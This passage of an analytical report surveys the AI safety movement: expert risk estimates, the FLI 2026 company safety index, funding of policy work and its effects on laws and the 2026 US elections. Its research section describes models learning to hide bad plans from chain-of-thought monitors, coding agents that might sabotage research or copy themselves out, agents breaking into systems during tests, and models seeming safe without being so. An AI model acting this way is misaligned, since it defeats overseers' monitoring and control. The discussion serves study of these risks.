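| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
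| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

The safety researchers were more worried than the academics, and they also expected AGI to need fewer new inventions. The two groups therefore disagree partly about how soon AGI will arrive, so an academic and a safety researcher could have the same opinion of alignment research and still disagree about whether it will be ready in time.

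Field suggests that many sceptics have not met the arguments. For example, 63% of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that systems with very different goals will pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. People who knew the term well were less likely to think that others overstate the risk, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Some of that correlation may arise because people who are already worried read more about alignment. Field also gave each participant a short passage to read, in some cases by Stuart Russell, and it hardly changed anyone's mind. One passage is a weak test, but we would expect this result if the disagreement were about more than unfamiliar terms.

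The groups did agree on several points. For example, 77% thought that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17% thought that safety work often wastes time. Neither this survey nor the larger one asked whether current safety methods would be good enough.

### What people inside the field say

People who work on the problem tend to give higher estimates. Before the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leaders in AI safety and related fields, the organisers asked attendees to estimate the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published was 25%. They typically expected an even chance of AGI by 2033. People who think AI is harmless are unlikely to attend such a meeting, so the difference from the wider survey partly reflects who was invited.

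Several researchers at AI companies gave their own estimates of the risk in September, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that the companies were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control in the very near term. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects other estimates, including about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who gave no period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there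 was no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

These numbers cover different periods and outcomes, so averaging them would make no sense. The condition Williams attached to his number is more useful than the number itself. He assumed that nobody would give researchers more time or make companies behave differently, so his number doesn't cover what he would expect if someone did.

The non-profit Palisade Research interviewed twelve current and former employees of the leading AI companies. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he considered absurdly high, and said he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risk. Jeffrey Ladish had left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that Palisade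 found its interviewees through its own contacts and that safety staff are over-represented. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers to be suspicious of her too, because an AI company paid her.

### The state of the work in 2026

The Index that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published in July 2026 is the most detailed recent assessment of what developers' safety research has achieved. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June. Each expert graded the areas they knew best, and FLI averaged the results. The heading "existential safety" covers a company's strategy for controlling very advanced AI, its internal monitoring, its technical safety research and its support for outside researchers.

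| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D− | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

Existential safety was the weakest area across the industry. Reviewers found "no explicit safety strategy" even at the top three companies, which did better than the rest because of their research and support for outsiders. OpenAI had told FLI that it had a public plan for keeping AGI controllable, and pointed to a page on its website. Z.ai said it had a plan but had not published it because so much remained uncertain. The reviewers evidently wanted more than a statement of principles and a list of research projects.

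FLI is not a neutral examiner, because it campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, and one of the 37 indicators is whether a company's leaders endorsed FLI's 2025 statement. Russell, who signed that statement, was one of the seven reviewers. The reviewers also depended on what companies chose to disclose, so a company with good unpublished research could get a bad grade. Anthropic's D+ is good evidence that it has not convinced a panel of informed critics, but weaker evidence that its research is failing.

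The reviewers' comments on particular methods are more useful. One objected to relying on interpretability research because "detection is not prevention". That is true, but a developer who detects a dangerous plan inside a model can stop using the model. Even perfect detection would achieve little if the developer kept using it. The reviewers noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier promises to pause when a model became too dangerous, and that OpenAI's leaders could overrule its safety advisers.

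The same reviewer also complained that interpretability ignores how people use a system, and this is harder to answer. A model may have no bad intentions and still help a criminal or encourage a suicidal user. Another reviewer thought alignment was arguably working "too well" in such cases, because the model was trying to please the user. Alignment research could achieve its own goals and still leave this problem for others to solve.

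Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. In chain-of-thought monitoring, developers check this reasoning for signs of bad intentions, usually with the help of another model. The method works only while the written reasoning reflects what the model is really doing. If developers reward or punish a model for what it writes in its reasoning, the model may learn to hide a bad plan instead of giving it up. OpenAI has urged other developers not to train models this way, but in May 2026 it reported that it had accidentally done so, to a limited extent, with some models it had already released. It corrected the training process and said it had found no clear evidence that the models had become harder to monitor.

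This episode is both encouraging and worrying. OpenAI looked for the mistake, found it, fixed it and published it, which is how a maturing field should work. But OpenAI had made the mistake despite knowing the danger better than almost anyone, and nobody had noticed before release. The finding is also OpenAI's own, and a lack of clear evidence does not show that the method still works. In its answers to FLI, OpenAI supported the principle of not training models to hide their reasoning. It did not tick the principle that models should reason in ways people can understand, so it may be keeping open the option of systems whose reasoning monitors could not read at all.

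OpenAI also told FLI that it monitored its internal coding agents and recognised that a capable model might sabotage research or copy itself out of the company. But outside safety tests of the model in question finished only after many OpenAI teams were already using it. In 2026, AI agents from several developers broke into other organisations' systems in tests or training, so the safeguards in use did not reliably contain even that year's models.

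Hope that safety research will catch up rests partly on AI doing more of it. OpenAI's Superalignment team planned to automate alignment research, and the company still lists this among its safety projects. Systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine can already propose changes to themselves and test whether the changes help, though *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* cautions that this does not by itself show that general intelligence is about to accelerate. The same tools speed up both safety and capability research. Benchmarks can measure whether a model has become more capable, but there is no equally good measure of trustworthiness, since a model that has become safer and one that has become better at seeming safe may get the same score. AI assistance could therefore help capability research more, unless companies deliberately give more of it to safety.

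### What would change people's minds

The evidence that research will fail is weak. A few gifted people have worked on the problem for two decades and are pessimistic, but most researchers in the field arrived recently and have had capable models to study for only a few years. The evidence that research will be late is stronger. Models are improving faster than the field is growing, developers have no agreed plan, and the head of one leading company says he needs more time. The evidence that developers might not use what researchers find is strongest, because it does not depend on a forecast. Companies have already weakened promises to pause, and at least one has used a model widely before outsiders finished testing it.

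MIRI's staff expect serious problems to begin when a system becomes much more capable than those on which researchers tested their methods, so another well-behaved chatbot would not reassure them. A better test would be for researchers to use one generation of models to predict the next. Before anyone trained the new models, they would publish detailed predictions of how those models would behave in dangerous situations. If the predictions were right for several generations, including after a large jump in ability, it would be hard to argue that alignment was close to hopeless. Yudkowsky might reply that the jump to superintelligence will be larger than any of these, in which case no experiment on weaker systems could persuade him and he would need something closer to a proof.

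The same test could also count against the optimists. One team would secretly train models to pursue hidden goals, and other teams, with full access and the best available methods, would try to tell those models from normal ones. If they failed, and did worse with each generation of models, Anthropic would have the kind of evidence it promised in 2023 to act on, and its case for continuing to build frontier models would be much weaker.

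People who mainly fear that research will be late should watch the gap between what a model can do and what its developers understand about it. They would have less reason to want a slowdown if developers began to find most serious faults before using a model, if AI systems produced alignment results that independent researchers could check and repeat, or if AI capabilities stayed level for a long time. People who think a slowdown is unnecessary should reconsider if each new model arrives before anyone has explained the failures of the last.

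No laboratory experiment can settle whether developers would use a method once they had it. The best evidence would come from a safeguard that plainly works, isn't required by law, and either delays a company by several months or greatly reduces its revenue. If the leading developers all adopted such a safeguard and kept it while a rival did without, the case for binding rules would be much weaker. Anthropic's six-week delay provides a small amount of this kind of evidence.

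## Did large donations cause the turn to policy?

By McAleese's count, the policy side of the movement grew much faster than technical research between 2022 and 2025. Fear that research won't be ready in time could explain this, but so could large donations, since a few very rich donors have paid the salaries of many policy analysts and campaigners.

Some critics think money is the main explanation. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then advising President Trump, complained of "propaganda money", which according to Fortune (2025) came largely from people in effective altruism. The Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, says that a network of donors around Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, has spent $5.9 billion, and that more than $611 million went to candidates, political non-profits and AI safety organisations. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*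 points out that the Bull Moose Project itself has financial ties to an institute overseen by Trump's former chief of staff.

The larger figure is a poor measure of spending on AI because Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which is at the centre of the network, also funds global health, scientific research and farm animal welfare.

Money could have changed the movement in several ways. A donor could have told an organisation to change course. Donors could have favoured organisations that already preferred policy, so that these grew faster than the rest without anyone changing their mind. Or an organisation could have turned to policy for its own reasons and then used donations to do much more of it. If donors told organisations to change course, the changes should have come soon after the money and in the direction the donors wanted.

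### The main gifts

The table lists some of the largest or most disputed gifts since Musk's in 2015. The sums for OpenAI, Horizon, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) and RAND come from Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published in October 2023.

| Date | Giver | Recipient | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | OpenAI | $30 million | Work on AI safety |
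| 2019 to 2021 | Open Philanthropy | Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) | About $102 million | Policy research and advice |
| May 2021 | Vitalik Buterin | Future of Life Institute (FLI) | About $665 million at market prices | Unconditional |
| 2022 | Open Philanthropy | Fellowship later run by the Horizon Institute | Nearly $3 million | Technology staff for Washington |
| 2022 | FTX Future Fund | Many longtermist projects | No reliable total, because the fund collapsed before paying all its grants | AI among other causes |
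| By July 2022 | Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed mainly by Jaan Tallinn | Centre for the Governance of AI | Over $600,000 | Governance research |
| Late 2022 | Open Philanthropy | CAIS | $5.2 million | Support for the centre |
| April 2023 | Open Philanthropy | RAND | $5.5 million | Research on risks from advanced AI |

Open Philanthropy paid for both kinds of work. Its 2017 grant to OpenAI was more than four times FLI's whole first round of research grants, and its later grants to CSET totaled more than three times the OpenAI grant. These grants show that policy research received money early, and CSET might not exist without that money. They are the grants that attracted attention, though, so they do not show how Open Philanthropy divided its whole budget.

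Open Philanthropy, one of the movement's main funders, was much less generous to campaigners. Apart from its contribution to FLI's 2015 research grants, it gave FLI only $626,000, all of it in general support between 2016 and 2020. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute* explains its doubts about the first of the general grants. FLI wanted to persuade universities and cities not to invest in companies that make nuclear weapons, but Open Philanthropy thought this unlikely to change much because it saw only a weak link between stigma and government policy. Nine years after Open Philanthropy expressed these doubts, FLI tried to attach stigma to superintelligence.

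According to the Future of Life Institute's *Finances*, Tallinn is the only donor who influences its positions, because he has sat on its board since it began. But he also co-founded the institute, so he was hardly an outsider who used donations to change its direction.

The collapse of the FTX Future Fund is a rough test of whether campaigning depended on growing budgets. The fund closed when Bankman-Fried's company FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. The movement lost one of its largest sources of money four months before the pause letter, which began its most active period of campaigning. The test is rough because the fund had supported many other causes and because FLI had a much larger donor of its own.

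### Vitalik Buterin's gift

Buterin co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. The creators of another cryptocurrency, Shiba Inu, sent him half of all their coins to promote it. When the price soared in 2021, he expected the bubble to burst and hurried to sell some coins and give the rest away, half to a medical relief effort in India and half to FLI.

FLI raised $482,000 in 2020. In 2021 it declared contributions of $670.5 million, according to ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*. Almost all of this was Buterin's gift, usually valued at about $665 million.

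That figure is the number of coins multiplied by their market price, which is what buyers paid for the last few coins traded. Nobody could have sold so many coins at that price, because someone selling a large share of the supply soon runs out of buyers willing to pay it and has to accept less. Other owners may also sell when they expect this to happen. After Buterin's donation to India, the coin's price fell by 33%, according to Fortune (2021).

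FLI reported a loss of $123.6 million on the assets it sold in 2021 and had $537.1 million at the end of the year. Buterin estimates that FLI raised about $500 million from the coins, far more than he had thought possible.

Little of this money stayed in FLI's own accounts. The table, taken from FLI's *Statements of Financial Position*, shows what happened to the money in 2022.

| | Millions of dollars, rounded |
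|---|---|
| Net assets at the start of 2022 | 537.1 |
| Grants to other charities | −372.7 |
| Losses on investments | −150.8 |
| FLI's own programmes and administration | −6.3 |
| Donations, interest and dividends | +4.4 |
| Net assets at the end of 2022 | 11.6 |

The statement gives only a total for the grants. Kindora's *Future of Life Institute*, an entry in a database of grant-makers, lists grants of $162.6 million to establish the Lightcone Foundation and $25 million to establish the Future of Life Foundation. Kindora dates both to 2025, but at least the larger grant must be misdated, since FLI had only $5.1 million at the end of 2024. Cause IQ records the smaller one in 2022. If FLI made both grants in 2022, they account for half of the $372.7 million.

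FLI says part of Buterin's gift serves as an endowment. It raised only $85,000 from individual and new donors in 2024 and says the endowment covered the rest of its spending. Yet its tax return for that year shows $21.1 million in contributions, probably because a related charity now holds the endowment and passes money to FLI as needed.

FLI calls the gift "unconditional" and says that Buterin has no formal or informal role in its decisions. He has since said he disagrees with its political work, according to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety*. He had liked FLI's plans to reduce biological, nuclear and AI risks, promote peace and improve how people reason. By his account, FLI justified its later move towards cultural and political action by the approach of AGI and the need to counter AI companies' heavy spending on lobbying.

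Buterin worries that political campaigns with "big money pools" can produce solutions that are both authoritarian and fragile. Governments might ban open-source AI, for example, or let one approved company take over AI development. He would rather fund defensive technology, and has recently put about $40 million into research on secure hardware and systems.

Buterin, FLI's largest donor, therefore did not order its turn to politics and would have preferred that it had not happened, but his gift made that turn easier. A charity that has to ask its donors for money every year may lose its income if it ignores their wishes. FLI could ignore Buterin's wishes because his gift was unconditional and it already had the money.

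### The congressional fellows

In 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. It paid them through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy had "effectively created" in 2022. Horizon trains people with technical knowledge and helps them find one- or two-year placements, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy (2023).

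The three senators leading work on AI legislation for Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license advanced AI, had a fellow who had come directly from OpenAI. A 1970 law allows non-profits to pay such fellows, and other groups, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also do so.

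Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that fellows should not work on subjects in which their funders have an interest. He thought Open Philanthropy had such an interest because of its ties to AI companies. For example, Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and an Open Philanthropy official sat on Anthropic's board.

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, also worried about distraction from present harms, and thought licences would entrench the few companies able to get them. Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University feared Congress might pass only one law on AI before losing interest, so it would matter a great deal who chose its subject.

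Remco Zwetsloot, who runs Horizon, replied that it does not pursue particular policies, test applicants for belief in long-term risks, or direct fellows to particular offices. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, said Open Philanthropy had played no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows. Levine also argued that rules for frontier models would cost OpenAI and Anthropic more than they would cost smaller companies. Moskovitz promised to give any profit from Anthropic to his philanthropic work. The senators' offices that answered said the senators made their own decisions, or that the fellow had little to do with AI.

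Politico found an August 2022 Open Philanthropy description of the fellowship that fits poorly with Horizon's reply. It said it would consider people "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". But the same document said the programme valued ideological diversity and did not expect a particular worldview. Applicants may also have selected themselves, since people who already worry about catastrophe are more likely to notice a fellowship whose funder shares that worry.

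Jeff Alstott, a researcher at RAND, tried to influence Congress more directly. In April 2023 he sent a licensing proposal to several people at another philanthropic network and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff. Open Philanthropy gave RAND its $5.5 million for AI research the same month, and another $10 million for biosecurity in May. RAND said funders cannot influence its findings.

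These facts are good evidence that donors gained access for people who shared many of their concerns, but weaker evidence that donors decided what legislators wanted, because Politico identified no provision that a fellow had added on a funder's behalf. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, had also publicly opposed licensing that June because it "looks like picking winners", which is evidence against the idea that Anthropic was buying itself a licensing system.

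Both sides agreed that Congress had too few experts of its own. Without the fellows, many offices would probably have relied more on lobbyists for AI companies. Publishing who pays each fellow would address the objection about secrecy, but not the complaint that critics such as Raji had much less money to place their own fellows.

### Political money in 2026

By 2026 people on both sides were spending openly on elections. Much of the money went through super PACs, American political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates.

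Opponents of strict regulation organised first. Their network, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 with a promise of $100 million and later announced $140 million in commitments. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. The network wants a single, light federal law to override state laws. An allied group, Build American AI, began a $10 million advertising campaign, and a marketing agency working for it offered influencers $5,000 for each TikTok video, according to reports quoted by Pixel Envy.

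Supporters of regulation founded Public First a few months later to counter it. Anthropic has given $40 million to the network's non-profit, Public First Action, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026). Anthropic stipulated that its money not be spent on elections, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave the network $1 million, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). The stipulation may matter less than it seems, because a non-profit that uses Anthropic's gift for research and public education has more of its other money left for elections.

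In March 2026, FLI launched its own $8 million advertising campaign, "Protect What's Human", aimed at voters in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, TAG24 reported. FLI does not accept donations from companies trying to build AGI, so its advertisements and Anthropic's gifts were funded separately.

Totals for the election vary widely.

| Measure | For stricter regulation | For lighter regulation |
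|---|---|---|
| Press figures after the election | Public First alone: over $63 million | Leading the Future alone: at least $54 million |
| Federal filings up to 6 November | All such AI super PACs: $44.4 million | All such AI super PACs: $27.9 million |

The figures in the first row come from NDTV Profit, and the figure for Public First is the group's own. Gage took the figures in the second row from a tracker of federal filings. The filings cover more groups but show less money because they include only independent expenditures, which are money spent urging people to vote for or against a federal candidate without coordinating with any campaign. A group's own total can also include spending on staff, issue advertisements, and state elections. For example, Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting a candidate for governor of Florida, which would not count as a federal independent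 expenditure. The filings may also miss some late spending, since the final reports were not due until 3 December.

The figures differ even for a single contest. Leading the Future's support for a Senate candidate in South Carolina was $3.2 million according to the filings. NDTV Profit reported more than $4.1 million, and other press reports gave $4.8 million. In a New York Democratic primary centred on Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI law, the groups' reported spending adds up to $23 million, while Sledge found $21.3 million in federal records.

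By either measure, supporters of regulation outspent their opponents in this election, but they were not necessarily the richer side. Leading the Future still had more than $20 million left, and would have had more if Brockman had not withdrawn a second gift of $25 million after protests from OpenAI employees. Election totals also exclude what companies spend on lobbying, which they disclose separately. Elon Musk alone spent more than $445 million on the 2026 elections, though not specifically on AI. According to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), the cryptocurrency industry spent $170 million of the $250 million that it and the AI groups spent together.

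The beneficial-AI movement also doesn't account for all the money on the regulation side. White argues that the two networks look like competitors, OpenAI and Anthropic, each pushing regulation in the direction it prefers. If White is right, Anthropic might have spent some of its money on politics even if nobody had written a pause letter.

### What came first

FLI began campaigning when it had little money. The 2015 letter on autonomous weapons, the 2018 pledge and the 2020 letter to the European Commission all came before Buterin's gift. In 2020 it spent only $469,000 in total. An organisation with famous supporters can publish an open letter on a very small budget.

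After the gift, FLI opened its $25 million research programme and did not call for a pause for another 22 months. In that time OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. If the money had caused FLI's turn to politics, FLI would have had little reason to wait for either release. By the end of 2022 FLI had also transferred or lost nearly all the money, although a related charity probably still held some of it for FLI's use.

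Money did greatly increase what FLI could do. It spent $8 million on advertisements in 2026, about 17 times its total spending in 2020. It devoted 3% of its spending to outreach in 2015, and 11% of a much larger budget to media and outreach in 2024. By then its best-paid staff included a director of policy, a director of US policy and a director of communications.

In Washington, money came both before and after the change. Open Philanthropy had paid for CSET and planned the Horizon fellowship before ChatGPT made AI a popular subject in Congress. One of Jesse Hunt's colleagues at Leading the Future complained to Newstalk ZB that their opponents had spent a decade building think tanks, and the complaint has some merit. But *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) describes several more well-funded think tanks that appeared in 2023, only months after ChatGPT.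 Their donors were probably responding to the same events as the researchers who signed the pause letter. Super PACs that support regulation came later still, after their opponents had promised $100 million.

The dates therefore count against the idea that donors ordered the turn to policy, but donors may still have favoured people who already wanted it. If half the movement had always preferred policy, and funders began giving that half most of the new money, the policy side would soon employ far more people, as McAleese found, without anyone losing confidence in research. Job counts would look the same if people had really changed their minds. Organisations' own explanations for changing their minds, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's, are better evidence, though few would give money as their reason.

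### Money for technical research

FLI's funding for technical work did not fall as its policy spending rose, as it should have if donors had simply lost interest in that work. Its 2021 programme was worth almost three times its first two rounds of research grants together, though it covered existential risks in general and not only AI. The programme's research fellowships paid postdoctoral researchers in the United States, Britain and Canada $80,000 a year, with up to $10,000 more for research expenses (Future of Life Institute, 2022). The first postdoctoral fellow, Nisan Stiennon, went to Berkeley to work on agent foundations, the theory of how an ideal reasoner should act.

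In 2023, the year of the pause letter, FLI gave $9.9 million to other charities, about 60% of its spending. The share was 49% in 2024. Some of these grants may have paid for policy work, so their total is an upper limit on what FLI spent on outside research.

Governments have begun to fund technical research as well. In 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute launched a £15 million fund for alignment research, with grants of up to £1 million and free computing power, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #62*. FLI had called for such public funding in its pause letter, so some policy work has helped to pay for research.

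Donors can still spend money much faster on elections than on research programmes, which first have to find enough good researchers to pay. Anthropic's $40 million for Public First Action is more than the roughly $34 million in FLI's research programmes of 2015, 2018 and 2021 combined, and a donor can spend that much on advertisements in a few months.

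## Has campaigning changed law and public opinion?

A campaign's effects are much harder to establish than its cost. New AI laws have had many supporters, and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 would have put AI on legislators' agendas without any campaigning. The movement's influence is easiest to trace where campaigners asked for something specific before ChatGPT's release, or where officials explained why they acted.

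### The European Union's AI Act

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published an open letter in June 2020, while the European Commission was preparing a law on AI. The signatories asked the Commission to consider what AI might be able to do in future and to resist industry lobbying. FLI counts over 120 signatures, far fewer than its later letters attracted.

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, regulated AI according to its use. It classed software for sorting job applications as high-risk, for example, but not spam filters. The draft had no separate rules for general-purpose models, which have no single use, so most duties would have fallen on the companies that built products with them. FLI argued that the original developers should have duties too, and Max Tegmark testified about this in the European Parliament in March 2022.

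EU governments agreed on a version of the AI Act that covered general-purpose AI on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. They had been negotiating it for months, so ChatGPT can't have been the reason.

The final law, agreed a year later, has two levels of duties. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, give information to companies that build on them, follow copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must also test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against hackers. These duties have applied since August 2025. The treaty drafted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sets a limit one-tenth as high and would ban training above it.

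Europe would probably have regulated these models eventually without FLI. The Parliament rewrote its version in 2023 with chatbots in mind, and other campaigners, academics and some governments had also noticed the gap. But in November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace the binding rules with codes of conduct. The rules were easier to defend because governments had already accepted the principle. FLI's most likely contribution was to help get the subject into the negotiations early. It did so before ChatGPT and a year before calling for a pause, so its policy work was not simply a reaction to either.

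### The British summit and institute

The extinction statement of May 2023 is more clearly linked to a government's decisions. Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic six days before CAIS published the statement, and announced an international summit on AI safety eight days after. He quoted the statement in a speech that October.

Delegates from 28 countries, including the United States and China, met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Those countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most advanced models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration did not require them to act, but it is hard to imagine those governments signing it a year earlier.

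Sunak also announced an AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, to test frontier models. It grew out of a taskforce that the government had promised £100 million in April 2023, before the extinction statement. The taskforce was originally meant to help Britain build and adopt AI as well as make it safe. In June the government chose the investor Ian Hogarth to lead it. He had recently warned in the *Financial Times* about a race to "God-like AI". Britain would therefore probably have spent the money anyway, but perhaps much less of it on safety research.

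Sunak had other reasons to hold a summit, since he wanted Britain to become a centre of the AI industry. The company heads he met in May were themselves warning about extinction, and he might have listened to them even without any public statement.

### American state laws

The movement helped write a California bill, SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. CAIS's lobbying arm was one of its sponsors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost when a smaller model used in a hospital or power grid might be more dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, then signed the RAISE Act after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law.

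| Measure | Result | Main duties for developers of the largest models |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Vetoed in September 2024 | Write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, hire outside auditors, and not release a model with an unreasonable risk of causing mass deaths or similar harm |
| SB 53, California | Signed in September 2025 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents to the state, and not punish whistleblowers |
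| RAISE Act, New York | Signed in December 2025, in force from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, normally within 72 hours |

None of these measures would pause AI development. SB 1047 came closest, because it might have required a developer to keep a dangerous model off the market, but the developer could still have continued training others.

Without the campaign, California would probably have had no SB 1047 and might not have had SB 53 so soon. The practical difference is limited because the leading developers already published their own responsible scaling policies. The main change is that California can now fine a company up to $1 million per violation for breaking its published promises. For a company that earns $20 billion a year, that maximum is 0.005% of revenue. The company can still change its framework if it publishes the new version and explains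 why.

Congress nearly prevented these laws. In May 2025, technology companies used their influence in the Trump administration to promote a ten-year ban on states enforcing their own AI rules, according to Ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), an Israeli report on a Politico investigation. The House passed the ban as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it.

Opposition to the ban was weaker than the margin of the Senate vote suggests. Even Senator Ted Cruz, who had championed the ban, voted to remove it once a compromise had collapsed and the ban was clearly going to fail. Its opponents included Republican governors and state attorneys general who wanted to keep their powers, people worried about children's safety online, and musicians worried about imitations of their voices. The beneficial-AI movement was only one part of this coalition, and the Senate might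 well have voted the same way without it.

The movement may have gained more from the attempt than it contributed to defeating it. Ynet reports that the attempt provoked former officials, consumer groups, antitrust campaigners and AI engineers to organise together, which led to the 2026 election spending.

### Public opinion

The Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, has asked Americans for several years whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel "more excited than concerned", "more concerned than excited", or equally both. The share who were more concerned was 37% in November 2021 and 38% in December 2022. It rose to 52% by August 2023 and was still about 50% in June 2025.

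Almost all of the increase came in eight months that included the pause letter, the extinction statement and most people's first experience of a chatbot. We cannot tell from Pew's figures which of these mattered most. But the share did not rise over the next two years, while FLI and others kept campaigning, so their later work had little visible effect on general worry before the incidents of 2026. The question also doesn't mention extinction, so someone worried about cheating in schools would give the same answer as someone worried about superintelligence.

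Campaigners run their own polls on the policies they want. In one that FLI published in October 2025, 64% of Americans thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe, or should never be developed. This shows that few people object to FLI's position when they hear it. But few people would say they wanted any product before it was proven safe, and respondents did not have to weigh the possible consequences of delay, such as going without a medical treatment or China building superintelligence first.

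Worry about AI has also ranked low among voters' priorities. According to the libertarian Cato Institute (2026), fewer than 1% of the electorate in an October poll by the *New York Times* and Siena called AI and data centres the most important issue in their vote for Congress. Voters in a Gallup poll ranked them tenth out of eleven issues, ahead of only climate change. After the election, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan asked people what had driven their vote, and AI came last among the options, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

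In the NBC exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor, according to Nazzaro and Frazin in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. Other reports of the poll say these figures refer to AI and data centres together.

These results are compatible because the pollsters asked different questions. A voter can call prices, health care, immigration and AI all major factors, but can choose only one as the most important. Naming AI in the question may also remind people of a worry they would not have mentioned themselves. So even if 56% of voters in an exit poll considered AI important, it may still have changed fewer than 5% of votes.

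Voters could not name AI as their top concern in the NBC exit poll because it was not among the six answers offered, according to the list in Adevărul's *Doi din trei americani dezaprobă activitatea lui Trump* (2026). The Blaze (2026), a conservative outlet, was therefore wrong to treat the top concerns voters named in exit polls, such as the economy, democracy and immigration, as evidence that AI had not decided the election.

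Voters with little interest in an issue can still support strong rules on it. When Buchanan asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on, people put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. A legislator who votes for an AI law may win few votes, but would probably lose few unless opponents spend heavily to punish them.

### Candidates in the 2026 midterms

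Leading the Future set out to do that, although its opponents, led by Public First, outspent it. The table shows the results for Congress. The first two rows come from NDTV Profit, which reported before the last races were called, and the third comes from Gage.

| Group | Aim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public First | Elect supporters of stricter regulation | 10 of 17 won |
| Leading the Future | Elect supporters of lighter regulation | 41 of 48 won |
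| Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance | Defeat candidates seen as too close to the AI industry | All 11 targets lost |

Leading the Future had a success rate of 85%, but many of its candidates were in safe seats, and it lost all three of the competitive general-election races it entered. White found the same pattern in the cryptocurrency industry's largest super PAC, which won all 74 races in which its candidate was the clear or likely favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. A group can raise its success rate by giving small sums to candidates who would win anyway.

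The 11 defeats in the last row need similar caution. Both groups counted Jon Husted, a Republican senator from Ohio, so the total includes only ten different targets. Nine of the ten were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats.

Public First supported candidates from both parties, so its results help to separate the effect of money from that of the national swing. The four Democrats Gage names all won, while four of the five Republicans lost. All nine had the same backer and similar positions on AI, so party probably mattered much more than either.

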